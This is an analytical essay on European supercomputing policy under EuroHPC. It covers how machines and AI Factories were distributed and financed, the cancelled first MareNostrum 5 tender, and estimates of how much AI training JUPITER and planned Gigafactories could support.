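Buying a supercomputer brings less money into the local economy than the machine costs. MareNostrum 5 cost EUR 151.41 million, but a French company won the contract and American companies made the main chips, so much of the money must have left Spain. An economic study would greatly overstate the benefit if it counted the whole price as local spending. The study would also need to leave out engineers who would have had similar jobs at the centre anyway.

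The Union's half of the money pays for a machine twice as large as the states' half alone would have bought, though it gives the host no guaranteed computing time. The host's researchers can run bigger jobs, and its engineers learn to operate a bigger system. For a country that wants to stay in supercomputing, this experience is probably worth more than the heat or the publicity.

### Eight sites in eight countries

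In June 2019 EuroHPC selected its first eight sites. It gave the three large machines to Finland, Italy and Spain, and the five smaller ones to Bulgaria, Czechia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovenia.

Whether this was a balanced distribution depends on what one counts. Three of the eight sites are in countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later, which is a respectable share for countries with a little over a fifth of the EU's population. But their machines are small. The Bulgarian, Slovenian and Czech systems had peak speeds of 6, 6.8 and 15.2 petaflops, according to HPCwire's *After Roadblocks and Renewals, EuroHPC Targets a Bigger, Quantum Future* (2021). Together they have about 3% of the eight machines' computing power. (This adds peak speeds to LINPACK speeds for LUMI and Leonardo, which slightly flatters the small machines.)

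Governments had to pay a large part of the price themselves, so a poorer country could hardly have applied for a machine like LUMI without partners. Spreading the same money over more sites would also have bought less computing power, judging by LUMI's much lower price per petaflop. A large machine abroad is more useful than a small one at home to scientists who need thousands of GPUs at once, but the small one may well be better for a country trying to build up its own computing centre.

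Germany and France hosted none of the first eight machines. By September 2021 each intended to host an exascale machine, according to a conference talk by Leonardo Flores Añover, the European Commission's senior supercomputing expert, reported in HPCwire. Germany is now the host of JUPITER, and France of Alice Recoque. Over the two rounds EuroHPC has therefore placed machines in most of the large member states and several small ones, but the most powerful have gone to governments that could pay for them.

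### How the five-year rule became easier to avoid

In the preamble to the 2021 regulation, the Council of the European Union called for an "equitable and balanced distribution" of machines. It pursued this mainly by requiring a host to wait five years before bidding for another high-end or mid-range machine.

The rule applies to the whole country, so the centres in Stuttgart and Garching have to wait until June 2027 along with Jülich. But Germany can still help pay for another country's machine, and a country that has only been a partner can bid to host at any time.

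The wording bars a host from calls for the next generation of "such supercomputers", which could mean machines of the same class or of either class. Under the first reading, Greece could bid for an exascale machine while it hosts the mid-range DAEDALUS, but under the second it would have to wait.

The rule also does not favour countries that have never hosted, and the Council did not list geographic balance among the selection criteria.

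In 2024 the Council gave hosts several ways around the five-year rule, though it has never amended the rule itself. The table compares the 2021 regulation with the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU)2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative for start-ups* (2024), the text that ministers were due to approve in May 2024.

| | 2021 regulation | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
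| New AI-optimised machine for an existing host | No such class | Possible, because the five-year rule does not name this class |
| Upgrades per machine | One | No limit |
| When a host can apply for an upgrade | One to three years after its selection | No limit |
| Cost of an upgrade | Up to 30% of the original purchase cost | No limit |
| Union's share of the purchase cost | Up to 35% | Same percentage as for the original machine |

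Existing hosts can also apply to turn their centres into AI Factories if their machines have enough capacity to train large AI models.

Barcelona's upgrade to MareNostrum 5 would have been impossible under the 2021 rules. It costs about EUR 129 million, half of it from EuroHPC, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract signed to boost MareNostrum 5's AI capabilities* (2026). The total is about 85% of what MareNostrum 5 itself cost. The 2021 rules would have capped the upgrade at about EUR 45 million and the Union's share at 35%, and Barcelona would have had to apply by June 2022.

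The changes are defensible on practical grounds, because the Council wanted AI computing quickly and the existing hosts already had buildings, electricity and experienced staff. But they also make the five-year rule much less restrictive. According to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, only Spain, Germany and Poland have two AI Factories each. Germany is still barred from ordinary high-end and mid-range calls. EuroHPC has linked smaller national sites to AI Factories, which spreads services more widely than hardware.

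Parliament and the Council then disagreed about where the much larger AI Gigafactories should go. On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) proposed that balanced geographical distribution should help a bid meet the criteria on potential impact. The proposal would not have reserved a site for any region, but it could have decided between two similar bids.

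The Council of the European Union left out Parliament's sentence when it adopted the amendment a month later. The adopted criteria cover a bid's technical quality, its likely effect on European AI, and its finances. A member state must also commit its share of the money before the call opens. This financial condition will probably affect where the sites go more than Parliament's sentence would have, because the experts will have no bid to compare from a government that cannot make the commitment. An AI Factory can also grow into a Gigafactory, which gives current hosts another advantage.

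### The failed vote on MareNostrum 5

EuroHPC's members lost more than a year because they could not agree on who should build MareNostrum 5. When Barcelona presented its plans in June 2019, the machine was expected to cost EUR 223 million over five years. The EU was to pay half, and Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Croatia would pay the rest, according to Spain in English, an online newspaper.

The French company Atos bid for the contract against the American company IBM and the Chinese company Lenovo, which bid jointly. Atos offered a machine with a more European supply chain, while IBM and Lenovo offered a more powerful one at a better price, according to a Politico report summarised by Data Center Dynamics. In a preliminary assessment, EuroHPC's advisers reportedly ranked the IBM-Lenovo bid first for quality and price. But it missed the threshold for "EU added value", meaning the benefit to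 European suppliers, and the advisers recommended Atos.

Spain reportedly refused to accept the recommendation. A government spokesperson told Politico, "We expect the best supercomputer possible for the researchers." The Board voted on whether to adopt the selected tender, but EuroHPC recorded that the result "did not achieve the needed majority." EuroHPC cancelled the procurement in May 2021 (EuroHPC JU, 2022).

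Press accounts differ on who opposed Spain. HPCwire describes a rumoured dispute between Spain and the Commission, while Tech Monitor, also drawing on Politico, writes that France wanted Atos. Both accounts can be true, but the Commission's position mattered more. France could only lobby for Atos, because it was not one of the states paying for the machine and so had no vote.

As the host, Spain was probably paying more than half of the national part. If so, it and the Commission could each block the other's choice. The official record is consistent with the press reports on this point, although the decision as quoted names no state or bidder.

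EuroHPC also gave a less political reason. Its executive director, Anders Dam Jensen, reportedly told the bidders that the specifications were no longer sufficient, and Girona said the same in public. EuroHPC JU later said the new tender would better meet changing requirements, including those of AI and of medical research during the pandemic. This is probably partly true, since two years had passed since the site was selected. But a need for more speed can hardly have been the main reason to start again, because the second tender required at least 205 petaflops, according to EuroHPC JU's *New call to acquire a world-class supercomputer in Spain* (2021), barely more than the 200 planned in 2019.

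In 2019 BSC's director, Mateo Valero, argued that Europe could not remain so dependent on computing technology from other continents, according to *MareNostrum 5 to include experimental platform*, an announcement from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office. BSC planned an experimental section for developing European chips. Spain's reported position was therefore not simply opposition to European technology, since a country could sensibly want such a section and still want the fastest available hardware for scientists using the rest of the machine.

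### What the second tender changed

EuroHPC opened the new tender on 3 December 2021 with an estimated value of EUR 151.41 million, according to the contract notice in Tenders Electronic Daily (2021), the EU's procurement journal. This figure is not comparable with the earlier EUR 223 million, which was a five-year cost. By mid-June 2022 EuroHPC had chosen Atos.

The winning machine included products from Lenovo and IBM, the two companies in the losing bid of the year before. Its general-purpose section uses Lenovo servers with Intel processors, and its storage uses IBM software, according to an Atos announcement republished by MESA, a trade association. ParTec, a German company, supplied these parts. The GPU section and the network use Nvidia technology. Atos won the main contract, but Spain still got much of the American and Chinese technology that the rival bidders would have sold it.

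The second design was also more powerful, with a peak speed of 314 petaflops, according to HPCwire's *Nvidia Superchips to Grace Atos-Built MareNostrum 5 Supercomputer* (2022). The Next Platform's *Atos Wins MareNostrum 5 Deal At Barcelona Supercomputing Center* attributes the increase over the original plan to the delay, during which computing power became cheaper.

The delay still meant lost computing time. If a 200-petaflop machine could have started 18 months earlier, it would have provided 300 petaflop-years of computing before the faster machine began. The faster machine would gain 114 petaflop-years on it each year, so it would need about two years and seven months to catch up. Researchers with a three-year grant in 2021 would have done better with the slower machine.

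The group paying for the machine also changed. EuroHPC JU's *MareNostrum5* (2022) lists Spain, Portugal and Turkey, but not Croatia, which was a partner in the 2019 plan. When a consortium takes four years to get from selection to a working machine, some of its members' budgets and governments are likely to change.

### How much a European supplier should count

In 2021 no European supplier could offer a fully European supercomputer because, as Añover acknowledged, no European company produced general-purpose processors or accelerators such as GPUs. The choice in Barcelona was therefore mostly about who would design, assemble and maintain a machine with foreign chips. Buying it from Atos kept engineering work and knowledge in Europe, which has some value in a crisis, but offered little protection if the United States restricted exports of the chips.

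Maria Demertzis of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, argued against favouring European suppliers. She found it strange to begin protectionism with research, which benefits so much from international cooperation. Añover answered that Europe had to reduce its dependence on other regions for critical technology. If a European machine is slower, a scientist is held back immediately, while any benefit from a stronger European industry may come ten years later and go to someone else.

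The scoring method determines how much performance a buyer gives up for EU added value. A bid that falls below a minimum threshold for EU added value loses regardless of its other scores, while a weighted score lets a bidder make up for a low mark on that criterion with higher marks on others. For JUPITER, EuroHPC gave technical value a weight of 50, and EU added value and collaboration a weight of 16, according to the award notice in Tenders Electronic Daily.

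Suppose bid X gets 90% of the technical points and 40% of the points for EU added value, or 51.4 points in total. Bid Y gets 80% and 90%, or 54.4. Y leads by three points before the experts consider cost and services, but X can still win by being cheaper. A government that cares mainly about speed can accept this scoring more easily than a threshold, because it can see in advance how large a technical lead would be enough.

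Lenovo, a losing bidder, went to court in 2020 to challenge the award of Leonardo to Atos and the requirements on EU added value. Its claims concerned equal treatment, sound administration and errors of assessment, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Lenovo Global Technology Belgium BV v European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2022). The Commission joined the case in support of EuroHPC. The court gave its judgment on 19 October 2022, and the case did not stop Leonardo from launching that year. EuroHPC was already defending a European preference in court when it had to decide on Barcelona.

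The 2021 regulation gave EuroHPC a firmer legal basis for preferring European suppliers in later purchases. EuroHPC must address supply chain security whenever it selects a supplier. It may also act as the first user of technology developed mainly in the EU, and the Board can restrict suppliers on security grounds if it justifies this in the work programme. These provisions do not specify how much speed or money EuroHPC should give up to buy from European suppliers.

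In January 2026 the Council of the European Union said that EuroHPC's work must rest "as far as possible on a European supply chain" while still using the best components. That wording would not have ended the dispute in Barcelona, since Spain could have cited it to argue for the best components and the Commission to argue for European suppliers.

Bull, formerly Atos's supercomputing business, now belongs to the French state. It won a EUR 387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, its largest order ever, according to The Standard's *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*. ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* reports that the machine will still use processors and GPUs from AMD, an American company. If Bull bids for a future machine that France helps pay for, the French government will have votes on a tender in which it owns a bidder.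 The other funders might want France to abstain, but if France pays more than half of the states' share of the cost, nothing can pass without its votes.

### Whether hosts or other taxpayers pay too much

EuroHPC gives the states that pay for a machine computing time in proportion to their payments, but it doesn't distribute industrial contracts that way. Spain, Portugal and Turkey paid for half of MareNostrum 5 and got half of its computing time, while the main contract went to Atos, a French company. The European Space Agency tries to place contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to that state's payments. If EuroHPC had done the same, Spain might have had less reason to object to Atos, but the buyers would have had even less freedom to choose the best bid.

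States that host no EuroHPC machines also help pay for them through the EU budget, and might feel that they are subsidising the hosts. Whether they are depends on how successfully their researchers compete for computing time.

Suppose a machine costs EUR 500 million and the Union pays half. State N provides 5% of the EU budget and is not in the hosting consortium. State H provides 20% of the EU budget, hosts the machine and pays the other half alone.

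| | State N | State H |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the EU budget | EUR 12.5 million | EUR 50 million |
| Paid directly | None | EUR 250 million |
| Guaranteed share of the machine's time | None | 50% |
| Share of the Union's time needed to break even | 5% | 20% |

If each country's researchers win a share of the Union's time equal to the country's share of the EU budget, the host and N both get time worth exactly what they paid. N's researchers then have 2.5% of the whole machine, worth EUR 12.5 million at cost. If they win only 2% of the Union's time, they get EUR 5 million worth, and N has in effect paid EUR 7.5 million for other countries' research. The host therefore receives a subsidy if its researchers win more than their country's budget share, not merely because the machine is on its territory. Awards by country are certainly uneven.

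Hosts can reply that this calculation leaves out the risk of rising electricity prices, which the states may bear alone. But the Union can share the running costs of high-end and mid-range machines, so the claim that hosts carry these costs is only partly right.

How the payers divide a machine's time also depends on whether running costs count. If a machine costs EUR 300 million to buy and EUR 200 million to run, and the Union pays half of the purchase price but no running costs, its share of the time would be 50% based on the purchase price alone and 30% based on the total cost.

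The Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation measures the Union's contribution in two ways. The preamble ties the Union's share of computing time to its contribution to the purchase, but the binding article on high-end machines ties it to the total cost of ownership, which is fairer to hosts. For AI Gigafactories, the Council chose the purchase measure, which favours public payers. The consortium that operates the site pays all the running costs. If the computing equipment costs EUR 1 billion and running it costs EUR 500 million, the Union can pay EUR 170 million, about 11% of the total, and receive 17% of the time.

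### Return by payment or by merit

Proportional return makes it easier for a minister to defend a payment, because the payment buys a known amount of computing time. The Flemish science department, for example, could not have promised its researchers extra capacity on LUMI if every hour had depended on a European competition. A guaranteed share also lets a country train new users whose first proposals would lose to those of experienced teams abroad.

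If a small state has more computing time than strong applications, one of its weaker projects may get GPUs that a much better project in a neighbouring country needed. States can now lend their spare hours to EuroHPC, but they have little reason to.

In 2021 the European Parliament favoured access based on merit, with periodic, open calls and peer review, and wanted the supercomputers open to scientists from every Participating State, according to Parltrack. This would help an excellent team in a country that had paid for no machine. A finance minister whose country had bought a supercomputer might object that researchers elsewhere could then use most of its capacity.

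The Council allocated the states' share of computing time according to payment and the Union's share mostly according to merit. This is a good compromise for high-end machines, because half of the time is enough to reward the states that paid and half is enough for a serious European competition. It works less well as the Union's share falls, because less time is then open to any European researcher. In an AI Gigafactory, that open part is at most 17% unless the states lend some of theirs.

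## AI Factories and what their machines can train

The Union and the states pay for an AI Factory's supercomputer in much the same way as they pay for JUPITER, and they divide its time by the same rule. The intended users are different, because the Council wanted start-ups and small companies to train AI models on public machines. Many of these companies had never used a supercomputer, so the Council added technical help and a faster way to get access.

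### What the 2024 amendment added

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2023 that European start-ups would be able to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers. The Commission proposed the legal change in January 2024, and it took effect on 9 July, according to EuroHPC JU (2024).

The Council of the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1732 del Consejo* (2024), the Spanish text of the amendment, defines a new class of machine, the AI-optimised supercomputer, intended mainly for training large general-purpose AI models and new AI applications. These machines follow the same rules on ownership, cost and computing time as high-end supercomputers, so the Union can pay up to 50% of the purchase price and 50% of the running costs.

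The running costs of these machines include the staff who help AI users. If electricity and maintenance cost EUR 40 million a year and the service centre costs EUR 6 million, the Union can pay up to EUR 23 million, half the total.

Each host must set up a "one-stop shop" where companies and scientists can get this help. The help covers algorithms, model testing, and adapting programs to run on many processors at once. A start-up that has only used eight GPUs will probably need advice before it can use eight hundred. The Governing Board must consider the quality of the support team, as well as the building and the power supply, when it chooses a host.

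The Board must also give start-ups and SMEs their own form of access. The Council set no minimum amount of time for them, but it limited access to projects that develop trustworthy and ethical AI in line with Union values. It did not define those terms.

EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* promises newcomers access within two working days through Playground, the smallest of the three routes for companies. The next route, Fast Lane, provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, according to Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency. That is about 23 GPUs running day and night for three months. A company that needs more has to apply for Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year.

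### Nineteen factories, not all with machines

EuroHPC chose the AI Factories in three rounds, which EuroHPC JU (2025) lists.

| Round | AI Factories chosen | Host countries |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden |
| March 2025 | 6 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland, Slovenia |
| October 2025 | 6 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain |

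There are still 19 AI Factories, in 16 EU countries. The first seven represent EUR 1.5 billion of EU and national investment, according to DatacenterDynamics.

EuroHPC has selected 19 sites as AI Factories, but many do not have their main machine yet. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) listed only future systems for ten factories. Six more were giving users access to an older EuroHPC machine, such as LUMI or Vega, until a new one or an upgrade arrived. The other three rely on JUPITER, Alice Recoque and DAEDALUS, which EuroHPC did not buy specifically for AI.

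Purchasing has moved at different speeds. Sweden's factory, Mimer, got its supply contract in April 2026, 16 months after selection, and expected installation later that year, according to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026). EuroHPC selected the factory in Poznań, Poland, in March 2025, but EuroHPC JU did not publish the Board's decision to open the tender for its machine until 17 November 2026. Companies in Poznań will have waited at least 20 months before a supplier could bid.

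### What an Antenna gets for its money

A country without an AI Factory can set up an AI Factory Antenna, a national support centre that connects the country's users to a factory in another country. EuroHPC chose 13 Antennas in October 2025. The European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) lists seven in EU member states (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six in partner countries (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom).

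EuroHPC originally budgeted EUR 35 million for about eight Antenna grants, according to Ideal-ist's *AI Factory Antennas*. It received 14 proposals and funded 13, at a cost of about EUR 55 million. The states match this money, so an average Antenna has a budget of around EUR 8.5 million.

Belgium's Antenna costs EUR 10 million over three years, half of it from EuroHPC. *Belgium joins the network of AI Factories and AI Factory Antennas* (Poelmans, 2025) lists 23 partner organisations, along with services such as technical support, data, training and legal compliance advice. The Antenna connects users to the factories in Finland and at Jülich. Ireland is also getting a EUR 10 million Antenna on equal terms, with access to Alice Recoque in France and Luxembourg's planned MeluXina-AI, according to ICHEC's *The EU and Ireland's Department of FHERIS announce the AI Factory Antenna*.

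An Antenna can also buy its own small AI system. Iceland plans one for tests and training courses, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025).

The call provides for remote access to the linked factory's supercomputer but does not specify the number of hours. Each Antenna must agree the terms with its factory in a memorandum of understanding. This gives it a much weaker claim than a paying partner, which knows its percentage before it commits any money. Belgian companies could already apply for the Union share of EuroHPC machines, so the Antenna's main benefit to them is probably local help with using the machines.

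If a country's companies don't know how to use a supercomputer, its government is likely to do more good by spending EUR 5 million of national money on advisers than by securing a small percentage of a machine. The percentage is worth more when companies already have the skills but keep losing competitions for computing time.

### LUMI-AI and its six paying states

LUMI-AI will be the main machine of Finland's AI Factory. EuroHPC selected Finland as host in December 2024, opened the tender in May 2025 and announced the contract with Bull on 31 August 2026. The EUR 387.8 million price includes delivery, installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half from the Digital Europe Programme, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the other half. They will divide the computing time in line with their investments, according to EuroHPC JU.

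The whole programme costs more than EUR 612 million, again split equally between EuroHPC and the states, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). About EUR 224 million of this is outside the contract with Bull and presumably covers running costs, the service centre and the quantum computer that will stand beside LUMI-AI.

Norway is contributing EUR 20.4 million, or 3.3% of the programme budget, and Sigma2 puts Norway's share of LUMI-AI at just over 3%. According to Sigma2, that share provides more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, Norway's most powerful national supercomputer. Sigma2 is not a neutral judge of its own purchase, but the comparison is believable because LUMI-AI is so large and new.

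| | LUMI | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paying states | 11 | 6 |
| Total budget | Just over EUR 202 million | Over EUR 612 million |
| States' half | About EUR 101 million | About EUR 306 million |
| Average payment per state | About EUR 9 million | About EUR 51 million |
| Norway's payment | About EUR 4 million | EUR 20.4 million |
| Norway's share of the machine | About 2% | Just over 3% |
| Time from host selection to supply contract | 16 months | 20 months |

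CSC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but less than twice LUMI's capacity for traditional supercomputing. CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* explains that recent GPUs have improved far more at AI work than at the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Norwegian climate modellers should therefore expect a smaller gain than Norwegian AI researchers, although the same payment covers both groups.

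The LUMI AI Factory's new machine is due in the second half of 2027. Its data centre starts operating only in late 2027 (Björkman, 2026, *LUMI AI Factory data center construction progresses in Kajaani*), so even a short delay would push the opening into 2028. Start-ups have been using the existing LUMI supercomputer through the factory since April 2025.

### Five LUMI partners that did not join

Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for LUMI but are not paying for LUMI-AI. EuroHPC, CSC and Sigma2 gave no reasons when they announced the contract, but what the five countries did instead suggests some.

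Sweden won its own AI Factory in the same round as Finland. The Netherlands won one ten months later and also has a stake in Alice Recoque. A finance ministry that has just agreed to pay for an AI machine at home will not be eager to pay for another in Kajaani. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Poland and Czechia are building their own AI Factories and still paying for LUMI-AI.

Belgium, Iceland and Switzerland chose Antennas that work with the Finnish factory, which keeps them connected to Kajaani at a much lower cost. Switzerland also has a large national supercomputer, Alps. EuroHPC did not allow a country to have both a stake in an AI Factory and an Antenna grant. But it opened the call for Antennas in May 2025, five months after choosing Finland's consortium, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the split between consortium members and Antenna countries.

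The price may also have mattered. The average LUMI-AI state pays more than five times what the average LUMI state paid, and Norway's bill has grown by about the same factor. Belgium would have struggled with such an increase because its regions had to find new money each time.

UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026) presents Estonia's decision to stay with LUMI as a way to continue the cooperation that already gives its researchers time on the machine. Building a comparable system at home was not a serious alternative for a country of 1.4 million people.

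*Accelerating European AI innovation for research and development activities* (LUMI AI Factory, 2026) describes the Finnish factory as pooling the resources of ten countries, although only six belong to the consortium. The other four are probably Belgium, Iceland, Latvia and Switzerland, which are linked to it as Antenna countries. If so, three of the five departing partners have moved to a cheaper kind of membership.

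### What users have trained so far

Demand for AI computing time exceeds what EuroHPC can supply. According to Reuters, its head of infrastructure, Evangelos Floros, said in August 2026 that it had to reject some applications for lack of capacity. He expected the shortage to ease as new machines started up from the end of the year. Start-ups get the time for free, however, so the shortage is weak evidence of what they would pay for it.

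The same report names two companies that have used EuroHPC machines to train foundation models, general models that others can adapt to particular tasks. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, has completed the initial training of one on JUPITER. Domyn, an Italian start-up, is training another. The report does not give the models' sizes or the GPU-hours used to train them.

The best-documented models are scientific and much smaller. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes BEAST, a model of the atmosphere trained on JUPITER and LUMI. One version has about 2.4 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) presents a family of small language models that researchers can use as a baseline for comparing training data or methods. The smallest has 130 million parameters. The team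 used Leonardo, JUPITER and two other machines at Jülich.

A Swiss project outside EuroHPC is a useful benchmark. *Apertus* (2025) describes training an open language model with 70 billion parameters on the Alps supercomputer. Training used 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and the main run took about 6 million GPU-hours.

The four winners of the AI Grand Challenge received EUR 1 million as well as their 8 million GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). If they divided the time equally, each got 2 million hours, a third of what Apertus used. These are large awards for a start-up. At EUR 1.20 per GPU-hour, the cost on the hypothetical machine described earlier, 2 million hours would be worth EUR 2.4 million.

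There is little independent evidence on how well the factories serve companies. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (Króliński and Lemke, 2026) draws on interviews with one AI Factory host, five start-ups and four industry or research bodies in Poland. The start-ups build products for fields such as healthcare and defence, and free computing time is useful to them. They also want quick decisions, protection for their data and an easy way to move between a factory and a commercial cloud. They value help from local staff as highly as the computing time.

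Five start-ups are a small sample, and both Polish factories were still waiting for their new machines, so the interviews are better evidence of what companies want than of what they have received. But they raise a question about the 2024 amendment, in which the Council wrote that these machines should mainly serve the development of large general-purpose models and large-scale AI applications. None of the start-ups in the study was developing a large general-purpose model. According to Króliński and Lemke, companies that develop such models often build their own data centres, as the French developer Mistral is doing with USD 830 million in borrowed money.

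An earlier study by the think tank interface found that the factories mostly offer general AI infrastructure. Only HammerHAI in Stuttgart focused exclusively on its region's strong industries. The limited regional focus may matter less than it seems, because a start-up can use a machine in another country, and hospitals and car makers can use the same hardware. Advisers are harder to share, and they benefit from knowing the local industry.

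### How much training JUPITER could do

JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia superchips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Its official speed of one exaflop comes from the LINPACK benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers. AI developers usually train with shorter 16-bit numbers. Each chip has circuits for these with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so the machine's peak for AI is more than twenty times its LINPACK speed.

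No program reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If developers achieve 40% of it on all the chips for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), they get:

23,536 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

With a round 24,000 chips, the answer is 7.5 × 10^25.

The 40% is optimistic. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* reports 320 to 395 trillion operations per second on each chip of this type, or 32% to 40% of the peak, but with only hundreds of chips at a time. Larger runs tend to be less efficient because more chips have to exchange results and more parts can fail. The Apertus figures (6.74 × 10^24 operations in 6 million GPU-hours) work out at 31%. The Apertus team estimated that, with interruptions and other overheads, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which lowers the rate to 21%. At that rate, JUPITER would perform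 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. JUPITER could reach 10^26 operations in about four months at 40% of its peak performance, or in under eight months at 21%.

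So Europe already has a public machine big enough for a training run of this size. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), which claims that the largest AI Factories, with up to 25,000 processors, can develop only "middle-range AI models". The Commission was arguing for much larger sites, the AI Gigafactories, so it had a reason to describe the existing ones as too small.

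A model's quality depends on the training methods as well as the number of operations, though. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress, and a European team without Anthropic's methods would get a weaker model from the same computation. The team would need additional computing time for experiments before the main run and for serving users afterwards. The Commission may still be right that Europe needs bigger sites, but JUPITER's size alone does not prove it.

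### Why nobody gets the whole machine

Using all of JUPITER for ninety days takes 50.8 million GPU-hours. The table compares this with EuroHPC awards, assuming that the winners used their hours on JUPITER at 40% of peak performance. This overstates the computing power of the Grand Challenge awards, which were for the older GPUs in LUMI and Leonardo.

The last column uses the common rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the reported figure.

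| Computing time | GPU-hours | Operations | Model size at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of JUPITER for 90 days | 50.8 million | 7.3 × 10^25 | About 810 billion parameters |
| The Union's half for 90 days | 25.4 million | 3.7 × 10^25 | About 410 billion |
| AI Grand Challenge, all four winners | 8 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | About 130 billion |
| Average Extreme Scale award | 3.4 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | About 54 billion |
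| AI Grand Challenge, average winner | 2 million | 2.9 × 10^24 | About 32 billion |
| Fast Lane maximum | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | Under 1 billion |

The Extreme Scale figure is the average award of 840,000 node-hours, converted to GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. Some Extreme Scale projects used nodes without GPUs, and individual awards can be well above the average.

The average Grand Challenge winner received 2 million GPU-hours, about a twenty-fifth of the hours in a 90-day run on the whole of JUPITER. On the older GPUs the winner used, those hours probably provided no more than about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or about a seventieth of 10^26. JUPITER's size explains very little of this gap, since 2 million GPU-hours would fall far short of 10^26 operations on a machine of any size.

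The Union could award far more computing time. Allowing 5% for maintenance, its half of JUPITER provides about 98 million GPU-hours a year, so a single run of 50.8 million would use 52% of its share. The same time could support 15 average Extreme Scale projects or more than 1,000 Fast Lane companies, and the Governing Board would struggle to justify to them why one team should get it. But the 2026 rules allow EuroHPC to hold a competition for open frontier models, which is the most obvious way to concentrate time on a few winners.

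The Union would also need Germany's agreement to use the whole machine at once, because half of the time belongs to Germany. Without that agreement, it could run the project on half of JUPITER for 180 days. With only 4,096 chips, the number in the Apertus estimate, a run of 50.8 million GPU-hours would take about 17 months, and competitors would probably have released several new models by then.

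This matters little to most companies. With the Fast Lane maximum, a start-up could further train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens of medical or legal text. That is a lot of specialised text, and such adaptation is closer to what the Polish start-ups were doing. CSC is designing LUMI-AI for such users, with an architecture that lets many groups use it at once.

A small state that wants a national language model is better placed than the table may suggest, because it controls its own share and can give all of it to one project. A 3% share of a machine like JUPITER is about 6 million GPU-hours a year, roughly what the main Apertus run used. Norway will have just over 3% of LUMI-AI, whose GPUs are newer. It could probably train a model the size of Apertus within a year, if its other researchers were willing to do without LUMI-AI in the meantime.

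## AI Gigafactories and their private majority funding

Private investors will pay for most of each AI Gigafactory. The Commission proposed these sites in 2025 because it considered AI Factories too small for frontier models, the most capable AI models. The Council of the European Union agreed in January 2026 and wrote in Regulation 2026/150 that it expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have.

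EuroHPC expressed this multiple as a number of chips. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) treat JUPITER as equal to about 24,000 H100s, an Nvidia GPU used as a common unit of AI computing power. A medium-sized Gigafactory must eventually match 75,000 H100s and a large one 100,000. At 40% of peak speed, a large Gigafactory would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, compared with about four months for JUPITER.

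The regulation contains no calculation to support the multiple. The better argument for a bigger site is that developers need computing time beyond the main training run. The Council defined a Gigafactory as a site for a model's whole lifecycle, from development to large-scale inference (running the finished model for users).

### Who pays for a EUR 4 billion site

The Union can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a Gigafactory's computing infrastructure, far less than the 50% it can pay for an AI Factory's machine. One or more Participating States must contribute at least as much as the Union. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest and all the running costs.

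If the computing infrastructure costs EUR 4 billion and the Union pays the maximum, the bill looks like this:

| Payer | Investment (EUR million) | Share of investment and computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 680 | 17% |
| Participating States | 680 | 17% |
| Consortium | 2,640 | 66% |
| Total | 4,000 | 100% |

Public authorities therefore control 34% of the computing time, and the consortium can sell the other 66%. These terms favour the public authorities. If the site costs EUR 300 million a year to run, the consortium pays another EUR 1.5 billion over five years, which brings its share to 75% of the total cost of EUR 5.5 billion in return for 66% of the time.

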